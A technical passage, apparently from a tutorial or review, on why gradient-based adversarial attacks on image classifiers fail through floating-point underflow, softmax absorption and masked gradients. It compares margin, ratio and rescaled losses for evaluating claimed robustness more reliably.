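Taking the sign ignores whether the classifier is very sensitive to a pixel or barely responds to it. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) measures the resulting error in direction. If $g$ is a gradient with $n$ nonzero entries, the angle θ between it and its sign satisfies

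$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

In the linear example, the weights are all the same size, so the cosine is 1 and taking the sign doesn't change the gradient's direction. If the weights followed a bell curve around zero, the cosine would be about 0.80 and the angle about 37 degrees.

Under a max-norm limit, the signed step is the best step of its size on a linear model, so its angle to the gradient doesn't matter. Under a Euclidean limit, a signed step whose cosine with the gradient is 0.80 makes only 80% as much progress as a step of the same length along the gradient. Ozbulak and colleagues saw this kind of inefficiency in their targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. When they held the total perturbation equal, the signed attack needed the most iterations.

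*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) raises a different objection, that the signed step can fail to converge even on a convex problem. It treats the signed step as a raw step in which each pixel has its own step size, α divided by the absolute value of that pixel's gradient entry. Under this rule, the input can keep jumping back and forth around the best point. This is usually acceptable for an attacker, who needs only one misclassified input, provided that the code saves it.

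### Euclidean normalisation and Adam

Dividing the gradient by its Euclidean length also removes the effect of confidence, and it preserves the direction exactly.

With a normalised step, α sets the total Euclidean distance moved rather than the change to each entry. A signed step with α = 2/255 changes all 3,072 entries by that amount and covers a distance of 0.43, while a normalised step with the same α covers 0.0078. On the linear model, the normalised step lowers the gap by 0.087 instead of 4.82, so the attack needs 133 steps instead of three. An attack limited to 100 steps would fail because its steps are too short, regardless of the gradient's size. Raising α to 0.43 brings the count back to three.

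Adam, an optimiser that many people use to train neural networks, also cancels the gradient's scale. It divides a running average of each gradient entry by the square root of a running average of that entry's square. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that without the averaging, Adam just takes the sign. Written out with the small constant η that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, the step for an entry $g$ is

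$$\alpha \,\frac{g}{|g| + \eta}$$

This is close to a signed step when $|g|$ is much larger than η, which is usually $10^{-8}$, and close to a raw step divided by η when $|g|$ is much smaller. In the linear model, the gradient entries at a gap of 11.5 are about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and Adam's first step is 99.5% of its full size. At a gap of 16.8, the entries are about $10^{-8}$ and the step is half size. At a gap of 21, the step is 1.5% of its full size. Ullah and Khojasteh found gaps larger than 21 for a tenth of their CIFAR-10 images. Adam therefore protects an attack against moderately vanishing gradients, but protects it less as the gradients shrink further.

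With common settings, Adam's running average of the squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand steps. If the gradient suddenly becomes much smaller, Adam keeps dividing by its old size and takes very short steps. This can happen when a targeted attack has already succeeded and the attacker wants to push the confidence higher. In an untargeted attack that is making progress, the gradient instead grows as the input approaches the boundary.

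### When a fixed step length is not enough

Signed or normalised steps succeed when an adversarial example exists within the limit, the gradient entries are not exactly zero, and the step direction remains useful as the input moves. A pixel does not change if its gradient entry is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero.

The linear model illustrates the first condition. Changing every entry by the full 8/255 lowers the gap by 19.3. If the gap starts at 21, no permitted change can fool the model, so the attack's failure is a correct result.

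Rounding can make a gradient exactly zero, which can stop signed steps completely. In *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial from the security-testing library SecML-Torch, 200 steps of signed PGD failed to fool a distilled digit classifier on any of three images.

The third condition failed for k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) introduced to make gradients useless. Ordinary networks commonly set each layer's negative outputs to zero. The defended network instead keeps the layer's $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, where $k$ is a fixed fraction of the layer's size.

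Suppose a layer keeps only its largest output and sets the rest to zero, and the two largest are 5.01 and 5.00. If a tiny change to the image raises the second to 5.02, the first drops to zero. The next layer then receives its signal from a different unit, with different weights, so the network's output jumps.

Between jumps, the network is linear and has an ordinary gradient. But that gradient holds only in the small piece of input space around the current image, and the network's output may slope differently in the next piece. Xiao and colleagues proved that as a layer with random weights gets wider, smaller changes to the input are enough to cross into a new piece. They argued that this destroys gradient information instead of merely hiding it, and they knew of no smooth approximation that an attacker could use.

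Normalising doesn't help here, because it changes the length of the step and the problem is its direction. Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps of standard PGD against the defence, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the difference between the top logits along a random direction, it stayed roughly constant, jumped, then stayed constant again, all within a change of 0.1% to the input.

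They broke the defence by making 20,000 copies of the image with random noise added at each step, computing a gradient for each copy, and following the average. The noise had a standard deviation of 8/255, wide enough to cover many of the small pieces, so the average reflected the overall slope of the region. They describe the method as finite differences, which would register the jumps by comparing the loss at separate points, but their printed formula averages ordinary gradients.

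After 100 steps, the attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence to 0%, where Xiao and colleagues had reported 13.1%. For an adversarially trained network, they had reported 50.0%, but the attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the defence. The attack takes a lot of computation, at two million gradients per image, but it shows that adversarial examples still existed despite the defence.

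SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients* repeats the exercise on five images. Signed PGD left accuracy at 100% when the attack returned its last point and at 60% when it returned the best point it visited. Averaging over 300 noisy copies lowered accuracy to 20%. Five images are too few to estimate a success rate, but the drop from 100% to 60% illustrates why an attack on a jumpy loss should save its best point.

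Small gradients and unreliable directions can also occur together. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a class, sometimes at random, and receives a reward if the guess is right. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% for the same network after ordinary training. They attribute the difference to gradients that are smaller and less stable in direction.

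If the attack takes signed steps and the gradient's entries are not zero, the gradient's small size can't explain PGD's failure, so its unstable directions must account for most of the effect. Zou and colleagues also found that adversarial examples from ordinarily trained networks still fooled the new ones, so much of the 56% reflects PGD's failure to find adversarial examples that exist.

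## Checking whether the gradient is small or exactly zero

Signed PGD moves a pixel by the full step even if its gradient entry is tiny, but doesn't move it if the entry is exactly zero. In exact arithmetic, softmax never outputs a probability of zero, so high confidence alone can't make the gradient exactly zero. With limited floating-point precision, though, underflow or absorption can still make it zero.

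Underflow happens when a number is too small for the computer's number format, so the computer stores it as zero. Absorption happens when the computer adds a small number to a large one and the small number is lost in rounding. Underflow stops an attack completely, but in the usual 32-bit format it requires a far larger logit gap than ordinary classifiers have. Absorption starts at gaps ordinary classifiers do reach and can send the attack in the wrong direction.

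### The gap at which the gradient underflows

A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits, and an exponent that sets its scale. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, has 24 significant binary digits. The smallest positive number it can represent with all 24 is $2^{-126}$, about $10^{-38}$. It can also represent smaller numbers, down to $2^{-149}$, about $10^{-45}$, but with fewer significant digits. These are called subnormal or denormal numbers.

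When a confident classifier is right, every term in the cross-entropy gradient for the true label contains the probability of a wrong class. The largest of these probabilities is about $e^{-\Delta}$, which falls below the smallest storable number when

$$e^{-\Delta} < 2^{-149}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \Delta > 149 \ln 2 \approx 103.28$$

Yu and Xu give this threshold for single precision in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*. They also give 16.64 for half precision (16 bits), where the smallest positive number is $2^{-24}$, and 744.44 for double precision (64 bits), where it is $2^{-1074}$.

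These figures are slightly approximate. Processors normally round to the nearest storable number, so the true cut-off can be up to 0.69 higher. It can also be lower for some pixels, because the computer multiplies the probability by the logits' own gradients. If a pixel changes the logit difference at a rate of only 0.2, its gradient entry reaches zero at a gap about 1.6 smaller.

Some systems replace subnormal numbers with zero to save time. Intel's *Developer Guide and Reference* describes one processor flag that does this to results and another that does it to inputs. PyTorch has a similar switch for CPUs, and its *torch.set_flush_denormal* documentation includes an example in which $10^{-323}$ becomes 0. Without subnormals, the smallest positive number in single precision is $2^{-126}$, and the threshold drops to 126 ln 2, or about 87.3. The gradient for an image with a gap of 95 could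 therefore be nonzero on one machine and exactly zero on another.

Gaps this large are unusual. In Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 test, only a tenth of the images had gaps above 21. Yu and Xu plotted the gaps of three CIFAR-10 defences, and two stayed below 10. The third, neural level sets, had gaps of roughly 5,000 to 25,000, large enough for the gradient to round to zero even in double precision. PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.12% after 100 steps, while the same attack with the margin loss lowered it to 40.07%.

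Yu and Xu also tested the effect of the gap directly by attacking one of the other two defences in half precision and rescaling its logits at every step to hold the gap at a chosen value. At large gaps, more entries of the perturbation were zero and the measured accuracy was higher. Above the threshold, the attack left the inputs unchanged, so the model kept its clean accuracy.

Yu and Xu repeated the test in single and double precision. The gap at which the attack failed rose with precision, as expected, but ordinary PGD, without rescaling, gave nearly the same accuracy in all three formats. They concluded that higher precision is not a practical remedy. However, this model's own gaps were under 10, below the underflow threshold even in half precision, so there was little underflow for higher precision to prevent.

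They also blame ordinary rounding for failures at smaller gaps, because the rounding error and the measured accuracy were both lowest at a gap of about 1. This evidence is weaker because rescaling the logits also changes the relative weights of the wrong classes in the gradient, which could affect the attack by itself.

### Absorption starts at a gap of about 16.6

A processor adds two numbers by lining up their binary digits and rounding off whatever doesn't fit, so in single precision 1 + 0.00000001 is exactly 1. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found this rounding error inside softmax while studying networks that start to generalise long after memorising their training data, and named it Softmax Collapse.

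The error comes from the way software computes softmax. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, explain that the standard libraries, including JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow, subtract the largest logit from all the others before taking exponentials, because a large exponential would otherwise exceed the format's range. If the classifier is right, the true class's exponential becomes $e^0 = 1$, and the denominator of softmax becomes

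$$1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_i)}$$

In single precision, the softmax denominator rounds to 1 when the sum over the wrong classes is $2^{-24}$ or less. With two classes, this happens once the logit gap reaches 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. The computed probability of the true class is then exactly 1, so the loss and the derivative for the true-class logit, $p_y - 1$, are both exactly 0. The derivatives for the wrong-class logits are computed directly from the small exponentials, so they stay nonzero until those exponentials underflow.

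Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, put the threshold at 23 ln 2, about 16. Their definition assumes that the computer cuts off surplus digits, whereas rounding to the nearest number gives 24 ln 2. (Half precision underflows at the same gap, 16.6, only because its smallest number happens to be $2^{-24}$.)

Barron and colleagues give an example with logits of 9 for the true class and −9 for each of the other two. The exact derivatives are −0.0000000305 for the true class and 0.0000000152 for each of the others, which sum to zero apart from rounding. The standard code returns 0 for the true class, so the derivatives no longer sum to zero.

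For an attacker, the missing term changes the gradient from a weighted sum of logit differences to a weighted sum of the wrong classes' logits:

$$\sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x (z_i - z_y) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

The computed gradient still has the terms that raise the wrong classes' logits, but it has lost the term that lowers the true class's logit. Suppose brightening one pixel of the cat photograph raises the cat logit at a rate of 3 and the dog logit at a rate of 1. The exact gradient entry is $p_{\text{dog}} \times (1 - 3)$, which is negative, so a signed step darkens the pixel and narrows the gap by 2α. After absorption, the entry is $p_{\text{dog}} \times 1$, which is positive, so the step brightens the pixel and widens the gap by 2α. Using the sign makes the error worse because the attack takes a full step in the wrong direction.

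How much absorption weakens PGD depends on the network. If changing each pixel moves the two logits in opposite directions, the gradient's sign is right even without the missing term. The correct direction also returns once the gap between the logits falls below the threshold. Prieto, Liu and Barron's groups all studied training, and none of them measured the effect on PGD.

But absorption is common enough to matter. Judging by the gaps Ullah and Khojasteh measured for their CIFAR-10 classifier, between a tenth and a half of the images are probably past the threshold in single precision. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for a million steps without weight decay, a penalty that limits the size of the weights. About half of the training images ended up with a loss of exactly zero.

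### What the libraries do

Debian's *softmax.cpp*, a copy of a PyTorch source file, gives the formula for the logarithm of softmax:

$$\log p_i = z_i - z_{\max} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j - z_{\max}}$$

Working through this formula by hand in single precision, for two classes, gives the following derivatives for the true class's logit:

| Gap Δ | Exact derivative | Computed derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.00004540 | −0.00004542 |
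| 15 | −0.000000306 | −0.000000358 |
| 16.5 | −0.000000068 | −0.000000119 |
| 17 | −0.000000041 | 0 |

The wrong class's derivative stays accurate in every row, but the true class's is already 17% too large at a gap of 15, so the gradient's direction shifts slightly before absorption removes that term.

The order of the subtractions matters too. According to a comment in PyTorch's CPU code, in a copy from Graph Technology Developers, programmers should subtract the maximum first and the logarithm second. If the code added the maximum and the logarithm together first, rounding would erase the logarithm for a top logit of 100 and gaps above about 12.5. Liu and colleagues write the formula in that riskier order, but the CPU code doesn't use it.

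PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.log_softmax* documentation warns against computing softmax and its logarithm separately. In a targeted attack with a logit gap of 110, the target's probability underflows to 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, whereas the combined function returns a loss of about 110 and a usable gradient. A separate softmax and logarithm in a defence's code is therefore a reason to suspect the gradients.

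Absorption still occurs in the combined function. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, used automated tests on randomly generated inputs to reproduce the problems that Barron and colleagues describe.

Barron and colleagues fix absorption by computing the true class's derivative as minus the sum of the others, which stays accurate up to a logit gap of about 88 in single precision. The corrected version of their code is the one to copy, because Maaz found that the first printed version returned invalid gradients when all but one of the logits were effectively minus infinity.

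A simpler fix is to convert the logits to double precision just before computing the loss. Liu and colleagues found that this was enough to solve the training problem they were studying, with the model's weights still in single precision. The conversion raises the absorption threshold to 36.7 but does little to prevent underflow, because the gradient returns to single precision as it propagates back through the network.

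### Defences that owed their results to lost gradients

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, uses a softmax temperature $T$, a number that divides all the logits before softmax. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender deploys the second network with $T$ set back to 1.

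At a temperature of 100, a network must output logits of 400, 200 and 100 to produce the probabilities that logits of 4, 2 and 1 produce at a temperature of 1. Training therefore pushes the logits to the larger scale. When the defender resets the temperature to 1, the gap between the two largest logits for this cat photograph is 200, and the gradient underflows in single precision. Carlini and Wagner measured an 83-fold increase in the size of the logits, which fits this explanation. Dividing the logits by a large constant undoes the effect.

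Signed PGD failed in this way on SecML-Torch's distilled digit classifier. It took 200 steps of 0.005 each, enough to cover the limit of 0.3 three times over, so it had not run out of steps. With the same settings but a loss based on the difference between logits, the attack fooled the network on all three images. Adversarial examples made on the first network also fooled the distilled one every time. The original attack had therefore missed adversarial examples that existed within the limit for these images.

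Large gaps between logits can be a useful warning even when rescaling the logits is not enough to fix the attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that uses a new training loss. Its largest logit was usually near 0 while the others were near −200. This reminded them of distillation, so they tried dividing the logits by a constant, but accuracy under attack fell only from 24% to 18%. They then attacked the network's internal features directly, using the distances by which the defence chooses a class, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

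A gradient can also become zero in the hidden layers, which come before the logits. In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) rebuilt a defence that pushes a network's hidden units into the flat parts of their activation functions. One version used sigmoid units, which map any number to a value between 0 and 1 and barely respond to changes in input when their output is near either end of that range. Another used ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero.

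In the sigmoid network, more than 98.2% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network. All the entries were zero for 97.9% of the images, so the fast gradient sign method left those images unchanged. The nonzero entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal. Even so, the attack succeeded on 62% of the images that had at least one nonzero entry, which is good evidence that a sign-based attack can use a very small gradient.

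Brendel and Bethge then reduced the gain of the sigmoids, the factor that multiplies their inputs, while computing the gradient. This hardly changed the units' outputs but made the gradient usable. They tested the resulting images on the original network:

| Saturated network | Clean accuracy | After the plain attack | After the stabilised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
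| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the ReLU network, the softmax was saturated, so Brendel and Bethge scaled down the last layer's activations instead. The two repairs are not interchangeable, because a loss that bypasses the softmax would not restore gradients lost in the sigmoid network's hidden layers. Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original defenders' code, so they couldn't be certain the same attack would work on the original networks.

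The third defence lost its gradients through unnecessary operations. Verma and Swami (2019) gave each class a binary codeword and trained a group of networks to predict one digit each. The defence picks the class whose codeword is closest to the combined output. It reportedly kept 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm limit of 0.031.

It also kept nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5. This is not credible because pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that limit can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Verma and Swami took the falling accuracy at larger limits as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues took the remaining 40% as a sign of it.

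The reason was in the code. Each network's output passed through a sigmoid and then a logarithm before entering softmax, and the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. In single precision, a sigmoid with an input of 20 returns exactly 1, because $e^{-20}$ is too small to change the 1 in the denominator of $1/(1 + e^{-20})$, the same absorption that occurs in softmax. The sigmoid's computed derivative is then exactly zero, so no gradient can pass through that network's output. A sufficiently negative input makes the sigmoid underflow to 0, and its logarithm is then minus infinity.

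Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the extra logarithm and switched to the margin loss, which reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to less than 20%. They made these changes together, so their result doesn't show how much each one contributed. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran every attack from five random starts, and counted a success at any step rather than only at the last. Accuracy fell below 5%, so stopping after the first set of changes would have overestimated the model's robustness.

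### A short check

Before trusting a high robust accuracy, a tester can log the logit gap, the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero, and the number format. These are best logged for each image, at the start of the attack and every few steps after, because an average can hide images that the attack never updated.

The gap needs comparing with the thresholds for the format in which the code computes the loss, which may differ from the format of the rest of the network:

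| Format | True class's derivative becomes zero | Whole gradient becomes zero | Whole gradient becomes zero, without subnormals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (16-bit) | 7.6 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 5.5 | 92.2 | 87.3 |
| Single (32-bit) | 16.6 | 103.3 | 87.3 |
| Double (64-bit) | 36.7 | 744.4 | 708.4 |

These figures assume that there are two classes, that the classifier predicts the true label, and that the code does the whole softmax calculation in the stated format. Many wrong classes with similar logits would raise the thresholds for absorption somewhat.

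The tester should count the zero entries in the gradient before the attack takes its sign. If every entry is zero, the attack cannot move that image. A few zeros may be harmless, since some pixels may have no effect on the output. The share of zeros in a comparable undefended network is therefore a useful baseline.

This count misses absorption, because the wrong classes' terms usually keep the pixel entries away from zero. A loss of exactly 0 with a nonzero gradient suggests absorption. The tester can confirm it by adding up the loss's derivatives with respect to the logits, which should cancel without absorption, apart from small rounding errors.

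If the logit gaps are too large for the number format, the tester can find out whether softmax was responsible by rerunning the attack with a loss computed directly from the logits. If the gaps are small and few gradient entries are zero, the number format probably isn't why the attack failed, and the tester needs a wider set of diagnostic tests.

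## Choosing a loss whose gradient does not fade

PGD can use any loss that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. Attackers mostly use cross-entropy for the true label because training code already computes it. Replacing it with a loss that doesn't saturate avoids both the tiny gradients of a confident classifier and the zeros caused by underflow.

The clearest test case is the neural level sets network, whose logit gaps are in the thousands. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is 81.30%, and its developers reported 43.17% under attack. Yu and Xu attacked it with several losses, keeping all other settings the same: 100 signed steps, a max-norm limit of 0.031, a steadily shrinking step size, and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

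| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| Margin loss on probabilities, with a guiding term | 79.69% |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 45.10% |
| Margin loss on logits | 40.07% |
| Cross-entropy with logits rescaled by the gap | 40.06% |
| Ensemble of attacks, at least 4,900 steps | 39.77% |

Changing the loss removes up to 39 points of apparent robustness, and 100 steps with a suitable loss come within 0.3 points of a far longer attack. (Anyone looking up the paper should rely on its main table of results, because the captions of two smaller ones appear to be swapped.)

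### The margin loss

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

This loss is $z_r - z_y$, the logit of the strongest wrong class $r$ minus the logit of the correct class $y$. It is negative while the classifier is right, zero at the decision boundary, and positive once the classifier is wrong. Its gradient is $\nabla_x (z_r - z_y)$, always with weight 1. The cross-entropy gradient multiplies the same term by $p_r$, the probability of class $r$, which is tiny when the classifier is confident in the correct class.

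The margin loss is −2 for the cat photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, and −10 when all three logits are multiplied by five. In both cases, lowering the cat logit by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1.

The margin loss contains no exponentials, so its gradient cannot be lost to softmax underflow or absorption. That seems to be the only change the attack needed on the neural level sets network. When logit gaps are in the thousands, the exact cross-entropy gradient would point in almost exactly the same direction as the margin gradient, as long as the runner-up led the other wrong classes by more than a few units. With unlimited precision, signed PGD would then take the same steps with either loss. The difference between 79.12% and 40.07% is therefore probably due almost entirely to rounding to zero.

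A drawback of the margin loss is that it depends on only two logits at any moment. A wrong class in third place has no influence, even if its boundary is the easiest to reach, and the gradient's direction changes abruptly when two wrong classes swap places. Croce and Hein also object that the margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient. This is a real problem for raw gradient steps but is unlikely to affect signed steps, which change only if the rescaled numbers overflow or underflow.

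The margin has to be computed on the logits, not the probabilities. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, use

$$L = \max_{i \neq y} p_i(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda \,\lVert p(x') - p(x) \rVert_2^2$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities for the clean image and $p(x')$ the list for the perturbed one. The weight λ falls to zero during the attack, so the last term only guides the early steps. With two classes, the gradient of the first two terms is $2 p_r p_y \nabla_x (z_r - z_y)$. At a gap of 11.5, that factor is 0.00002, about twice the factor for cross-entropy and just as useless at a gap of 10,000. The guiding term doesn't help either, because its gradient passes through the same saturated softmax. This explains the 79.69% in the table. On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, whose gaps are small,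 the same attack beats the margin loss on logits.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends only on what determines the classifier's decision, so that neither adding a constant to all the logits nor multiplying them by one would change it. They divide the margin by another difference between logits:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

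Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph, the loss is −2/3, and it stays −2/3 (−10/15) when all the logits are multiplied by five. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because dividing by the gap between the two largest would give −1 for every correctly classified image. The loss therefore needs at least three classes.

It improves the neural level sets result a great deal, but it leaves accuracy five points higher than the margin loss does. Working out the gradient suggests why. Let ρ be the size of the ratio, which lies between 0 and 1 while the classifier is right. Apart from a positive constant, the gradient is

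$$\nabla_x z_r - \rho \,\nabla_x z_{(3)} - (1 - \rho)\,\nabla_x z_y$$

For the cat photograph, ρ is 2/3. The step raises the dog logit with weight 1, lowers the ship logit with weight 2/3 and lowers the cat logit with weight 1/3. If the two strongest wrong classes are nearly tied, ρ is close to 1, and the step mostly pushes their logits apart instead of lowering the true class's logit.

The ratio loss is also more sensitive to the step size than the margin loss on this network. Croce and Hein ran PGD with three step sizes, each with and without momentum, using 100 steps and five random starts. Accuracy was between 40.21% and 42.30% with the margin loss and between 44.45% and 57.45% with the ratio loss. Accuracy with cross-entropy was 78.94% in all six versions, as expected if the attack hardly moved most images.

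On other models, the ratio loss can be much stronger. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 56.71% accuracy under the best version of PGD with the margin loss, but 35.15% with the ratio loss. Comparing the best result for each loss, Croce and Hein found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the ratio loss and never more than five points better. They chose the ratio loss for AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of four attacks, because its largest shortfalls were smaller.

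AutoAttack also uses cross-entropy. Raising cross-entropy continues to lower the confidence in the true class after the classifier has made a mistake. This helps against defences with random components, which may classify the input correctly again if the attack stops just past the decision boundary. For one such CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under attack was 7.19% with cross-entropy and 12.63% with the ratio loss.

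### Dividing the logits by a constant

A tester can also keep cross-entropy and compute it on $z/c$ for some constant $c$. The predictions stay the same, but the gap between logits shrinks by a factor of $c$. Croce and Hein tried this on 1,000 test images with the neural level sets network, with $c$ set to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the robustness estimate much more accurate.

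To give a usable gradient in single precision, the constant has to bring the network's gaps below the underflow threshold of about 103.

| Divisor | Gaps after division | Images with a usable gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 to 25,000 | almost none |
| 10 | 500 to 2,500 | almost none |
| 100 | 50 to 250 | those with an original gap below about 10,300 |
| 1,000 | 5 to 25 | almost all, though absorption affects those with an original gap above about 16,600 |

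The method is easy to apply to someone else's code, but no constant suits every image. Some images have no gradient if the constant is too small, but raising it too far makes all the probabilities nearly equal, and the gradient then gives every wrong class about the same weight, including those the attack cannot reach.

### Rescaling by the gap

Yu and Xu let each image set its own constant:

$$L = \text{CE}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad T = 1$$

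CE is cross-entropy, and the code recomputes Δ at every step. After rescaling, the gap is always 1, whether it was 0.5 or 25,000 before. The gradient factor is then 0.27 with two classes until the attack succeeds, and larger with more classes.

The code must treat Δ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, in a two-class model, the rescaled gap would be the constant 1 and the loss would have zero gradient. The code must also handle an exact tie between the top two logits, because a tie makes Δ zero.

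For the cat photograph, the rescaled logits are 2, 1 and 0.5, whichever version of the classifier produced them. The dog direction gets 62% of the weight and the ship direction gets 38%. Under plain cross-entropy, the dog direction got 73% or 99.3%, depending on the scale. Unlike the margin loss, the rescaled loss gives some weight to every wrong class, and it adds almost no computation.

This made no practical difference on the neural level sets network, where the results of 40.06% and 40.07% differ by one image in a test set of 10,000.

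### Recomputing the best scale at each step

Yu and Xu found $T = 1$ by experiment. The 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues derives a value instead. It assumes a fixed upper limit on the rounding error, and so looks for the scale that makes the useful part of the gradient as large as possible. Before an untargeted attack succeeds, this means choosing $t$ to maximise

$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\left(1 - p_y\right)$$

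where $p_y$ is the true class's probability after the code has multiplied the logits by $t/\Delta$. A larger $t$ increases the first factor but makes the classifier more confident, which shrinks the second. With two classes, the best value solves $t = 1 + e^{-t}$, which gives 1.28. If nine wrong classes tied for second place, it would be 2.10. These values are not far from 1, so there was little room for improvement.

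The best $t$ depends on the logits, so the attack recalculates it at every step. The right-hand side of the paper's formula for $t$ also depends on $t$, so an implementation has to solve it numerically or approximate it. The other three phases of an attack have their own rules. For example, after an untargeted attack succeeds, a larger scale is better until some probabilities underflow.

The measured gains are tiny. Accuracy on the neural level sets network fell from 40.15% with $T = 1$ to 40.12%, and the largest gain on any model was 0.19 percentage points. On both ImageNet models, the new version did slightly worse than the old one. Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so they have no results for two of the four phases they analysed.

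The comparison with other losses may also mix two step-size schedules. The 2025 paper uses a different schedule from the 2023 one, but its figures for cross-entropy, the margin loss and the ratio loss are identical to the earlier figures, so it probably reused them. If the figures are comparable, the plain margin loss, at 40.07%, does slightly better than the new loss on this network.

### Attacking each wrong class in turn

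An untargeted attack can head for the wrong class that looks closest at the start and miss another whose boundary is within reach. Sriramanan and colleagues give this as the reason for running a separate attack towards each wrong class $t$, for example with the loss

$$L_t = z_t - z_y$$

and counting the image as fooled if any of the attacks succeeds. Cross-entropy for the target label would also avoid the saturated start.

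AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the ratio loss:

$$L_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

On the neural level sets network, the untargeted ratio loss with five random starts left 44.50% accuracy, and the targeted form with one attack on each of the nine wrong classes left 41.16%. Part of the improvement may come from the extra computation of nine runs instead of five. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form did better on 35 of 36 models, by as much as 12 points, but on MNIST it did slightly worse on six of nine models.

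The number of attacks per image grows with the number of classes, from nine for ten classes to 999 for a thousand. Croce and Hein attack only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image, which keeps the computation manageable on ImageNet but could miss a class that ranks lower.

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a way to reach more classes with less computation. They found that untargeted attacks on robust CIFAR-10 models mostly produced the same few confusions, such as cats with dogs and planes with ships. Their loss rescales the logits, applies softmax, adds random noise to the resulting probabilities, and measures their Euclidean distance from the one-hot label. The noise varies the attack's direction within a single run.

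This loss gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss and the ratio loss on all 19 models that Schwinn and colleagues tested, typically beating the next best loss by about half a percentage point. It needs some tuning, since they chose the amount of noise for each model on a batch of 100 images. They did not test the neural level sets network.

### The gain on other models

Neural level sets is an extreme case. Yu and Xu tested 18 other CIFAR-10 models at the same or nearly the same max-norm limit, all of them trained to be robust. Replacing cross-entropy with the gap-rescaled loss lowered accuracy by between 0.86 and 7.58 points, with a median of 2.6. Five of the 18 show the range:

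| Training method | Cross-entropy | Margin | Ratio | Gap-rescaled | Long ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Robustness library | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.19% | 44.83% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

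In the last three rows, the margin and ratio losses are both weaker than cross-entropy. Schwinn and colleagues found the same on four of their 19 models. A tester who replaces cross-entropy with the margin loss can therefore report a slightly higher robust accuracy. The tester can avoid this by running both attacks and counting an image as misclassified if either succeeds, which takes twice as much computation.

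An attack with a better loss can still be much weaker than an ensemble of attacks. In the 2025 comparison, one CIFAR-10 model was trained to keep its decision boundaries far from the training images. Its accuracy was 47.69% when attacked with cross-entropy and 47.05% with the newest rescaled loss, but AutoAttack, an ensemble, reduced it to 39.76%.

### Whether rounding error explains the gain

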